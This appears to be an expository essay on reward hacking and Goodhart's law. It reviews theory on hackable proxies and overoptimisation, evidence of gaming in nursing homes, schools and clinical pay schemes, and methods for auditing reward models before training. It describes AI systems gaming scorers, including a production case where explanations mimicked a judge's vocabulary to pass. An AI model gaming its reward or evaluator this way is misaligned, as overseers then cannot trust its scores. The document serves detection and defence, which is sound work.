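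Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related result for agents that pursue a fixed objective defined purely by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the same setting, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capability does valuable work. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. Their result concerns agents that know their environment and maximise the proxy exactly, conditions very different from a modest amount of training against a rubric.

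### Hackable proxies

A more cautious approach is to ask whether *any* improvement in the proxy could make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

*J*₁ is a policy's expected total reward under the proxy, and *J*₂ is its expected total reward under the true objective. The two reward functions are *unhackable* on a set of policies if the set contains no pair π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ raises *J*₁ and lowers *J*₂.

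Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot simply cleans some rooms and leaves others, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more to the owner.

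The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first behaviour to the second raises the proxy score and halves the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general in finite Markov decision processes, which model environments with finitely many states and actions, when rewards depend only on the current state and action. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where small changes to the action probabilities in any direction stay inside the region. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, then both rank all the policies in the same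 order.

The set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, contains an open set. So do the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best possible score and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. In a region with volume, either two such sums rank all policies identically or there is some direction in which one rises while the other falls. The result does not extend to finite sets of policies. As long as the policies in such a set don't all behave identically, every reward function is unhackable with respect to at least one other that is non-trivial and not equivalent to it. This exception is little help with language models, because they sample words from probabilities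 that training can adjust in tiny steps.

The theorem shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. The definition covers any two policies, whether or not training would ever lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue doing so. Both policies in a hackable pair may also be better than the model was before training. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

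### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Someone who checks a score's coverage before training could foresee some of them more easily than others.

*Regressional* failure comes from an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in the proxy multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real. An audit can estimate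 this shortfall from ordinary samples if it has a better measure to compare with. True quality keeps rising with the proxy in this case, so the result is disappointing but does no damage.

In *causal* failure, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative. Auditors can detect this well by padding an answer and checking whether its score rises.

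*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation moves outside the range in which the relationship held. Longer answers may be better among the examples that trained the reward model, but stop being better at some length that none of those examples reached. Gao and colleagues compare this to a proxy that leaves out relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. An audit will miss it unless the auditor tests answers far more extreme than the model normally writes.

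*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises *adversarial* failure as what happens when adversaries try to game the chosen proxy. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. An audit could discover that the ratings reward a low admission rate, but it is much less likely to predict every trick a capable agent might find.

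### How far optimisation can go

Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy can be optimised before the results get worse. Their 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now many generations old. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score as the *gold reward*, a stronger measure used to check the results but not directly in the optimisation. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which typically rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

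For best-of-*n* selection, this formula fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation works against it. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence directly from *n*, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Setting α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration gives:

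| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Picking the best of 16 already achieves 90% of the possible gain. Selection beyond the peak lowers the gold reward, but it only returns to its starting level at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. A falling gold reward therefore doesn't show that the answers have become worse than the original model's.

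For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was *d*(α − β log *d*). Training moved the policy much further in KL divergence than selection did for a similar effect, so divergences can't be compared across the two methods. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty in effect worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

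The best-of-*n* formula also held beyond the data used to choose it. It was chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when the experiment was later run with up to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, which made it possible to predict the peak. However, these forecasts are of overall quality and don't identify which particular quality will suffer. They also require measuring the gold reward on part of the curve first. And because the gold reward was itself a model's score, the curves cannot show the loss of any quality that this score didn't reflect.

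Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified four possible shapes for this curve in methods that select among a model's outputs. As selection increases, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

Wahi also describes a case where gaming did not reduce the quality in question. A change to a system's prompt led its explanations to adopt an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is one case from production, not a controlled experiment.

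### Why a good correlation can fail at high scores

Developers often check a reward model by its agreement with people on ordinary answers. Optimisation selects answers with unusually high scores, which are rare in a sample of ordinary answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

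Suppose the error is independent of true quality. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, quality accounts for about half of an extreme score's advantage. But if the error is *heavy-tailed* (huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution) and quality is not, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. As *n* grows, the selected answers then improve for a while before drifting back to average quality. Quality ends up below where it started only if the largest errors tend to occur on bad answers, which could happen with a verifier that overrates confident fabrication the most.

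Heavy tails also make the usual KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³, so that one answer in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.03 nats from the original policy, but its average proxy reward is about 1,500 higher. With normally distributed errors of similar spread, the same divergence could raise the average error by only about 0.26. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024), cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), states the general conclusion in its subtitle, that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

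### When a correlated proxy stays safe

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) defined reward hacking relative to a reference policy, the policy from which optimisation starts. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explains that a proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation coefficient *r* above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For a language model, these would be the prompts and the answers it gives before training. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is also closer to what people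 usually fear, because it requires true reward to fall below the reference policy's level.

Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward, which they use to train policies against the worst reward consistent with the correlation. If *g* is the gain in proxy reward, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

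The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It takes the ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages it over the reference policy's behaviour. The limit holds only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy would never do. Rearranging it shows that a proxy gain cannot come with a true loss as long as

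$$\chi^2\le\frac{g^2}{1-r^2}$$

For best-of-*n*, χ² is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation required for the guarantee rises with *n*, from at least 0.42 when choosing from 4 answers to 0.76 from 16 and 0.91 from 64. These figures are for the worst case. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, selection increases true reward at every *n* as long as the correlation is positive.

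Chi-squared divergence also gives a warning where KL divergence does not. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy's KL divergence is only 0.03 nats, but its χ² is about a trillion because it made an almost impossible kind of answer a quadrillion times more likely.

The same limit applies to a single quality if *r* is that quality's own correlation with the proxy. The score may correlate strongly with overall quality but hardly at all with candour. When *r* is zero, the first term disappears and the limit cannot guarantee a gain, however little the policy has moved. Candour will not necessarily fall, and samples taken before training can help forecast its direction, but the score's strong correlation with overall quality is no reason to expect candour to stay at its current level.

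## Tests of the prediction in schools, hospitals and nursing homes

Institutions often reward people according to a published measure, so forecasts of this kind can be tested. Anyone can read the measure, name a quality it omits and see what happens to that quality once pay or reputation depends on the score. A fair test also needs a comparison group, because the quality might have changed anyway. Most of the researchers below worked with hindsight, but they could identify the omitted qualities from the terms of the incentive, without searching the results for something that had declined.

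A factory bonus is probably the simplest case. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, collecting more than 2,200 data points. They introduced a bonus for each piece produced, which rewarded quantity but not quality. Workers produced more, but quality fell. This was easy to predict, because a worker who speeds up has less time to take care over each piece. Results in nursing homes are harder to predict, because the same staff provide dozens of kinds of care, some of which have much in common.

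### Public reporting in nursing homes

In April 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the American agency that runs public health insurance for older people, began publishing comparable quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states. It extended this scheme, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, nationwide in November. The scores covered ten measures, mostly of residents' health, such as the share who were confined to bed or needed help with daily activities.

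Inspectors already visited each home about once a year and checked roughly 190 points covering quality of care, quality of life and administration. They cited a home for each point on which it fell below the minimum standard. Families could look up these citations but found them hard to compare. After the initiative, inspectors therefore still measured many qualities that counted for less with the public than the ten new scores.

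Homes stood to gain or lose residents. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that demand became sensitive to the published measures, and that scores improved on the reported dimensions but deteriorated on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the inputs that affect quality, so they seem to have shifted existing effort towards the reported dimensions, much like the agent with a fixed budget in the multitask model.

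Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, breaks the unreported qualities down further. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, and compares the change after April in the pilot states with the change over the same months elsewhere. Lu left out states that already had their own report cards. The number of citations followed parallel trends in the two groups before April, then rose in the pilot states and fell in the others.

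Homes in the pilot states improved on some of the published measures. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point from an average of 4.6%, and the share confined to bed also fell. Three other published measures (help with daily activities, transfers and depression) showed no significant change. Lu points out that even the best nursing may not restore a resident's ability to manage daily activities alone. Publishing a measure may do little if the measure is very hard to improve.

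Total citations rose by about 1.2 per inspection relative to the comparison states, with nearly all of the increase in quality of life and administration. The estimated change was close to zero for aspects of care that the initiative did not report. Lu tentatively suggests that some unreported tasks have much in common with the reported ones, while others only compete with them for nurses' time. The agency had chosen its measures mostly from the quality-of-care domain, so better work on those measures could also help with other kinds of care, and this may have offset the loss of time. Quality of life and administration had less to gain from that work.

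The extra citations have other possible explanations. Inspectors in the pilot states might have become stricter, but then they would probably have issued more citations for unreported care too. Homes might have started admitting healthier residents to improve their scores, but Lu found no significant change in residents' average health or in how much it varied. A bigger worry is that there were only six pilot states, so something unusual in one or two of them could have affected the estimate.

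Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that residents were worse off overall. Lu calls what the homes did "teaching to the test", but means it neutrally, because nobody knew how much each quality mattered to residents' wellbeing. If the published measures covered the most important qualities, the change could have been an improvement.

### Whether good intentions protect the unmeasured work

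The companion paper mainly tested whether nonprofit homes would behave differently. One theory holds that they have less reason to cut corners where nobody is looking, because they cannot distribute profits to owners. In Wang and Huang's terms, a nonprofit home would have a lower λ, meaning that the score influences its behaviour less.

The 1,035 nonprofit homes in the sample received fewer citations than the for-profit homes. But Lu found that they responded to public reporting in about the same way, with no significant difference on any outcome. Caring about residents may therefore give a home a higher initial standard without making it respond less when public reports begin to cover some of its work but not the rest.

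Nonprofits that received a larger share of their revenue from donations were more likely to perform worse on the unreported dimensions. One explanation Lu considers is that donors, like families, can judge only by what they see. This evidence is weaker, because only 542 of the nonprofits reported their donations and it is unclear whether the rest received any.

### Unreported care that improved

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, found a more favourable result for the same policy. Among patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay, they found that both reported and unreported care improved overall once reporting began. Unreported care improved especially in homes that scored well on the published measures or had improved a lot on them. In low-scoring homes, it stayed the same or got worse.

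The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "unreported" covers different things in each. Werner and colleagues measured other parts of patients' clinical care, which nurses can often improve with the same routines that raise the published scores. Lu's extra citations were mostly for quality of life and administration. Lu's companion paper also found no deterioration in unreported care, where the two studies overlap most.

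Timing could also matter, because the companion paper covers at most six months of public reporting. A home can move staff between tasks within weeks, but better training and management take longer to have an effect. Early data may therefore show the competition between tasks before any shared benefits appear.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. A well-run home may respond to a poor score by improving how it assesses all its patients, which improves much more than the published measures, while a home that is short of staff may be able to raise its score only by taking nurses away from other work. This is a guess at why the low-scoring homes did worse, but it fits the multitask model.

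How much the policy changed is still disputed. Nationally, its introduction was generally unrelated to the quality of homes, although homes with more competition nearby improved more than the rest. This would be expected if the pressure came from families choosing between homes, since a bad score would drive few families away from a home with no local rivals.

Another weakness of the published measures is that homes supply the data themselves. Hospital claims from 2011 to 2015 show 150,828 falls with major injuries among nursing-home residents, but homes recorded only 57.5% of them in the item that the public website uses. Some improvement in a published score may therefore come from changes in record-keeping rather than in care.

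Inspections avoid that problem, but they cover only the days when inspectors are present. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection in several core areas, and that nearly all of these responses drop away as soon as it ends. Anyone could have predicted that inspections would miss the quality of care on other days. Inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, even though they exaggerated how good the homes normally were. A gamed measure can therefore help people choose a home even if it is a poor guide to the care residents usually receive.

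### What school tests predictably leave out

School tests come closest to the forecast a developer would want to make from a reward model or rubric. American states publish standards that list what pupils should learn in each subject and year. A test can cover only some of them. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law that required annual testing from the early 2000s, schools with poor results faced sanctions.

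Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, examined two states' tests for features that would allow scores to rise without a matching rise in learning. The tests predictably left out parts of the curriculum. Finding these gaps requires no data on how pupils performed. An analyst can match each question in several years of past papers to the list of standards and see which standards rarely or never come up. The gaps matter because teachers can do the same.

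*"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) compared how often tests covered each standard with how pupils answered, using data on individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three states. A few standards typically accounted for a large share of the marks, while the tests consistently excluded others. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on what was likely to come up.

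The comparison doesn't prove that the tests caused the difference. Test designers may favour the standards that teachers consider most important, and teachers would spend more time on those even without a test. Some frequently tested standards may also be easier. The comparison also can't show that pupils got worse at the rarely tested material, because it compares performance on different standards rather than on the same standard before and after the stakes increased. It supports the claim that effort goes to what is scored more strongly than the claim that the neglected skills declined.

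Another approach is to compare results with a test that has no consequences for schools, usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found that state test scores rose considerably faster than NAEP scores in several states, including states with very different testing systems. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use earlier work by Ho to put the average gap at 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. They give about the same figure for two-year trends in the four states Jacob studied. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile.

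Small gaps like this can add up over several rounds of testing, but they don't show which skills teachers neglected. Reardon and colleagues list several possible causes. The two tests may cover different curricula, in which case the faster gains on the state test could be real learning. Schools may also have taught to the test, influenced which pupils took it, or cheated. Jacob examined individual questions from Texas and found that differences in the skills tested and the question formats explained the faster gains on the state test among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders.

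### Audit items inside the test

Daniel Koretz, an American specialist in educational testing, has proposed building the check into the high-stakes test itself. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) suggest keeping most of the test as it is and adding *audit items*, questions that cover the intended skills but avoid the predictable features that teachers can coach pupils to handle.

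In an invented example, a state test always asks for the area of a rectangle with both sides labelled. An audit item asks for the area of a room when pupils have to find the lengths from a floor plan. Suppose these are the results:

| Question | Correct in the first year | Correct three years later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual question | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Audit item | 50% | 53% | 3 points |

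The audit item was harder from the start, so we can't infer anything about coaching from the 10-point difference in the first year. The difference in gains is more informative. Pupils have learned to answer the usual question, but most of that improvement has not carried over to a slightly different problem about the same idea. They haven't become worse at the audit item, so this would be score inflation without damage.

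Pupils answer the audit items on the same day as the rest of the test and have the same reason to try hard, whereas on NAEP they may try less hard because nothing depends on the result. The designers can also choose audit items to match the state's own standards. But an audit item only works while it is unpredictable. If the floor-plan item appears every year, teachers will start having pupils practise floor plans, so the designers have to keep writing new items. They also have to think of a neglected skill before they can write a question about it.

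### Performance pay in India and Kenya

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a clear exception to the pessimistic forecast. Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran a randomised experiment in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Teachers in some schools could earn bonuses if their pupils' average scores in mathematics and language improved. The bonuses did not depend on science or social studies, so a simple forecast would have been that these subjects would suffer.

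After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses were ahead of those in the comparison schools in all four subjects:

| Subject | Bonus for teachers? | Advantage over comparison schools (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |

Pupils who read better can learn more from a science or social studies textbook, so work on language probably helped with the other subjects. The teachers may also have had effort to spare. Their attendance did not improve, but they reported giving more homework and extra classes. If a bonus makes people do more work in total, they don't have to do less of the work it doesn't reward.

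The tests were also difficult to game because they included questions meant to test understanding as well as questions that pupils could answer by rote. Drilling pupils on familiar questions would have raised only part of the score, but pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds of question.

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) report a different result from Kenya. They randomly assigned half of 100 primary schools to a scheme that gave teachers prizes for their school's results in the district exams. The prizes were worth up to 43% of a typical month's salary. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they did not attend more often or set more homework. The gains did not last after the scheme ended.

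The prize formula also penalised schools for pupils who missed the exam. More of the enrolled pupils then took the exam, but the dropout rate stayed the same. Here too, behaviour changed mainly where the formula rewarded it.

These results don't suggest that Kenyan pupils knew less than they would have without the scheme. The extra sessions seem to have added to normal teaching instead of replacing it, so the prizes led teachers to game the tests without doing pupils much harm. Both experiments rewarded teachers for test scores, and in both the unrewarded outcomes did not get worse. But the Indian experiment was the only one in which the easiest way to raise scores also taught pupils something useful beyond the rewarded subjects.

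### Pay for performance in medicine

Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can You Get What You Pay For?*, studied a large American health insurer that began paying groups of doctors extra for meeting targets on certain measures of clinical quality. They used the groups' published performance reports to compare changes in quality with those in a control group. They examined both rewarded and unrewarded measures, and found neither a major improvement in quality nor any notable disruption of care.

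This is reassuring for those who feared that doctors would neglect their unrewarded work, but it is a weak test of whether they would do so under stronger pressure. If the rewarded measures barely move, little effort has probably shifted towards them, so there is little reason to expect the others to fall. The payments may have been too small compared with the cost of changing how a practice works. Lu draws on the same paper to argue that nursing homes improved on only some of their published measures because a home will work on a measure only if the benefit is worth the cost.

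Researchers who find no harm to an unmeasured quality should therefore first check whether the incentive changed the measured one. The incentive in India changed it substantially, so the gains in science and social studies are much stronger evidence against the pessimistic forecast than the lack of disruption in American medicine.

### Which tasks compete

What best separates these cases is whether extra work on the measured task takes something away from the unmeasured one or helps it:

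| Case | Unmeasured outcome | Likely effect of work on the measured task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory bonuses in China | Quality of the goods | Takes time away from it | Fell |
| Nursing homes (Lu) | Quality of life, administration | Takes staff time away from it | More citations |
| Nursing homes (Lu) | Unreported care | Takes staff time but improves shared routines | No clear change |
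| Patients recovering after hospital (Werner and colleagues) | Other clinical care | Improves shared routines, if the home has capacity | Rose overall, but not in low-scoring homes |
| Bonuses for teachers in India | Science, social studies | Improves skills that pupils need for it | Rose |
| Prizes for teachers in Kenya | Results in other exams | Has little connection with it | No clear change |

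The American doctors are not in the table because their rewarded work changed too little to show what effect it would have had.

The third column is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was easy to fill in once the results were known. If science scores had fallen in India, the obvious explanation, that teachers took lesson time from science to teach mathematics, would have sounded just as convincing. The claim that competing tasks lose out becomes circular if falling results are the only evidence that the tasks compete.

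To avoid this, a forecaster would have to work out in advance what people will do to raise the score and what resources they will use. In a factory, a worker who speeds up has to save time somewhere, most obviously by taking less care over each piece. In a school, it would help to know whether teachers have free hours or a full timetable, and whether last year's exam papers are a good guide to this year's. Two schools with the same test and the same bonus could then get different forecasts.

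The nursing-home data come closest to such a test. In 2002 the agency published its list of measures, most of which came from the quality-of-care domain. A forecaster with only that list and the inspectors' 190 points could have predicted that unreported care would fare better than quality of life and administration. Lu's results fit that prediction, although Lu offered the explanation only after seeing them.

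## Auditing coverage before optimisation

The developers of a language model can test how their evaluation responds to different answers, whereas a forecaster of nursing-home quality in 2002 could only compare lists. Wang and Huang set out a procedure for such an audit. The auditor lists the qualities that matter for the task, asks experts or users how much each is worth, and measures how strongly the score responds to each. The auditor then ranks the qualities by weight ratio, and the developers monitor those with the lowest ratios or adjust the reward.

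Suppose doctors audit the medical assistant's evaluation by writing pairs of answers, with one answer clearly better than the other in a single respect. They might get these (invented) results:

| Quality | Value of the improvement to the company | Average rise in score | Rise divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3.6 | 1.20 |
| Tone | 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
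| Candour | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The last column ranks the qualities as the weight ratio would. Candour is by far the most exposed. Accuracy has a milder problem. It earns less relative to its value than completeness does, so the assistant may learn to add points instead of checking them.

The arithmetic is easy, but an auditor can go wrong well before that, by working from a poor list of qualities or measuring the responses badly.

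### Comparing the evaluation with a list

Exam writers have a standard tool for the first step, called a *test blueprint* or table of specifications. It is a grid, usually with course topics down the side and kinds of thinking, such as recall or interpretation, along the top. Each cell gives the marks available for that combination. Exam writers fill in the grid before they write any questions, then sort the finished questions into the cells to see whether the marks match the plan. If the blueprint for a history exam reserves 20 marks for interpreting sources and the finished exam has only 5, they can correct it before any pupil sits it. Holcombe and colleagues made a similar check as outsiders when they compared state tests with the published standards.

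An auditor can sort a rubric in the same way. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) had a language model assign every criterion in a set of chat rubrics to one of five dimensions, such as factual reliability or communication style. They found that the rubric for a single prompt covered between two and five of these dimensions. They sorted the criteria to explain the results of a training run, but the sorting uses only the rubrics, so it could be done before training.

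Auditing a blueprint reveals missing topics and badly chosen weights, but not bad measurement, because the blueprint records only what each item is supposed to measure. For example, a checker that awards candour points for any cautionary line would pass the audit.

Labels on a reward model can mislead in the same way. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, gives each answer 19 separate scores, labelled for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and combines them into one. The LessWrong post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* compares these scores with human judgements. On two structured evaluation datasets, 17 or 18 of the 19 scores predicted human preferences better than chance, but only one did on a more natural set of preference data. An auditor should therefore test a reward model on the kind of prompts that developers will use in training, rather than rely on its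 labels.

Many evaluations don't even have a clear list of what they should cover. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts examine how well each measured what it claimed to measure. They found that:

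- 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark should measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 61.2% treated it as a combination of several abilities.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Some gaps come from reusing whatever material is available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made from its questions won't predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. In 12.3% of the papers, the designers took all their questions from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some.

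Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. Two items would help an auditor directly: designers should state which aspects of the ability they have left out, and they should measure its components separately. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who examined the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also covers papers only up to 2024.

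People usually use benchmarks to measure finished models, not to train them, but the faults of benchmarks are relevant to training too. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same basic job of scoring a text's quality. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, and Gehrmann argues that they have repeated each other's mistakes as a result.

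### Changing one quality at a time

The most direct way to measure a response is to edit one quality of an answer, but edits rarely change only one thing. A sentence about what the assistant doesn't know makes an answer more candid, but also longer, and many reward models favour length. The auditor therefore needs other versions of the answer for comparison. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

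| Version of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 |
| Original plus a sentence of filler | 6.4 |
| Original plus a sentence about what the assistant doesn't know | 6.5 |
| Original with that sentence in place of a sentence of advice | 5.7 |

The filler version shows that 0.4 of the half-point difference between the first and third versions is probably a reward for length, not candour. The last version is the most useful for predicting what training will do, because candour takes up space that could have gone to advice. Replacing advice with candour in this way lowers the score by 0.3 points.

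A single answer is also not enough to show whether an evaluation rewards a quality. Suppose candour raises the score by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs. With 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the auditor can't tell a weak reward from a penalty. With 300 pairs, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.3.

Software engineers use a similar method, called *mutation testing*, to check their tests. A test suite can run every line of a program and still miss errors, for example because a test calls a function but never checks the result. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to", and runs the whole suite on every copy. The suite catches a fault if at least one test fails. If every test passes, the faulty copy has "survived", and the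 engineers have found something their suite doesn't check. A suite that catches 150 of 200 faults has a mutation score of 75%.

Some changes to a program don't affect what it does, so no test could catch them, and engineers have to discard the copies that contain them. Similarly, an auditor's edit meant to make an answer worse may do no harm, so someone who knows the subject should confirm that the answer got worse. Mutation testing also relies on the assumption that a test suite that catches small faults will catch most large ones. This assumption is riskier for reward models because they are prone to extremal failure.

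*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what is in effect a mutation test of medical rubrics. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways and recorded the average change in reward:

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer without changing its meaning | About +1 |
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
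| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrases show how much the reward varies when nothing important has changed. Deleting the key recommendation changed the reward no more than paraphrasing did, so this "mutant" survived. The mutant with the needless high-risk test also survived, because no criterion forbade the test. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key recommendation but names one extra item gains more than 6 points.

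A blueprint might not have revealed this problem. Even when the rubric includes a criterion for the key recommendation, omitting the recommendation can lower the score very little, because that criterion is only one of many in a weighted sum.

### Measuring the response from inside

Developers with access to a reward model's internal calculations can use them to examine how it responds to a quality. Wang and Huang suggest using the model's *gradient*, the rate at which the reward changes as a quality changes. But the model's input is text, which has no variable for a quality such as candour, so the auditor first has to find something inside the model that corresponds to candour.

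The software library *reward-lens*, written by Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, has a way to do this. A typical reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and calculates the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r = w\cdot h + b$$

To find a direction for candour, an auditor supplies pairs of texts in which one is more candid than the other. The library averages the differences between their values of *h* and scales the result to length 1, which gives the direction *v*. The gradient along *v* is $w\cdot v$. The library can also add different amounts of *v* to *h* and record how the reward changes. The gradient method still needs pairs, because they define the quality the auditor wants to measure.

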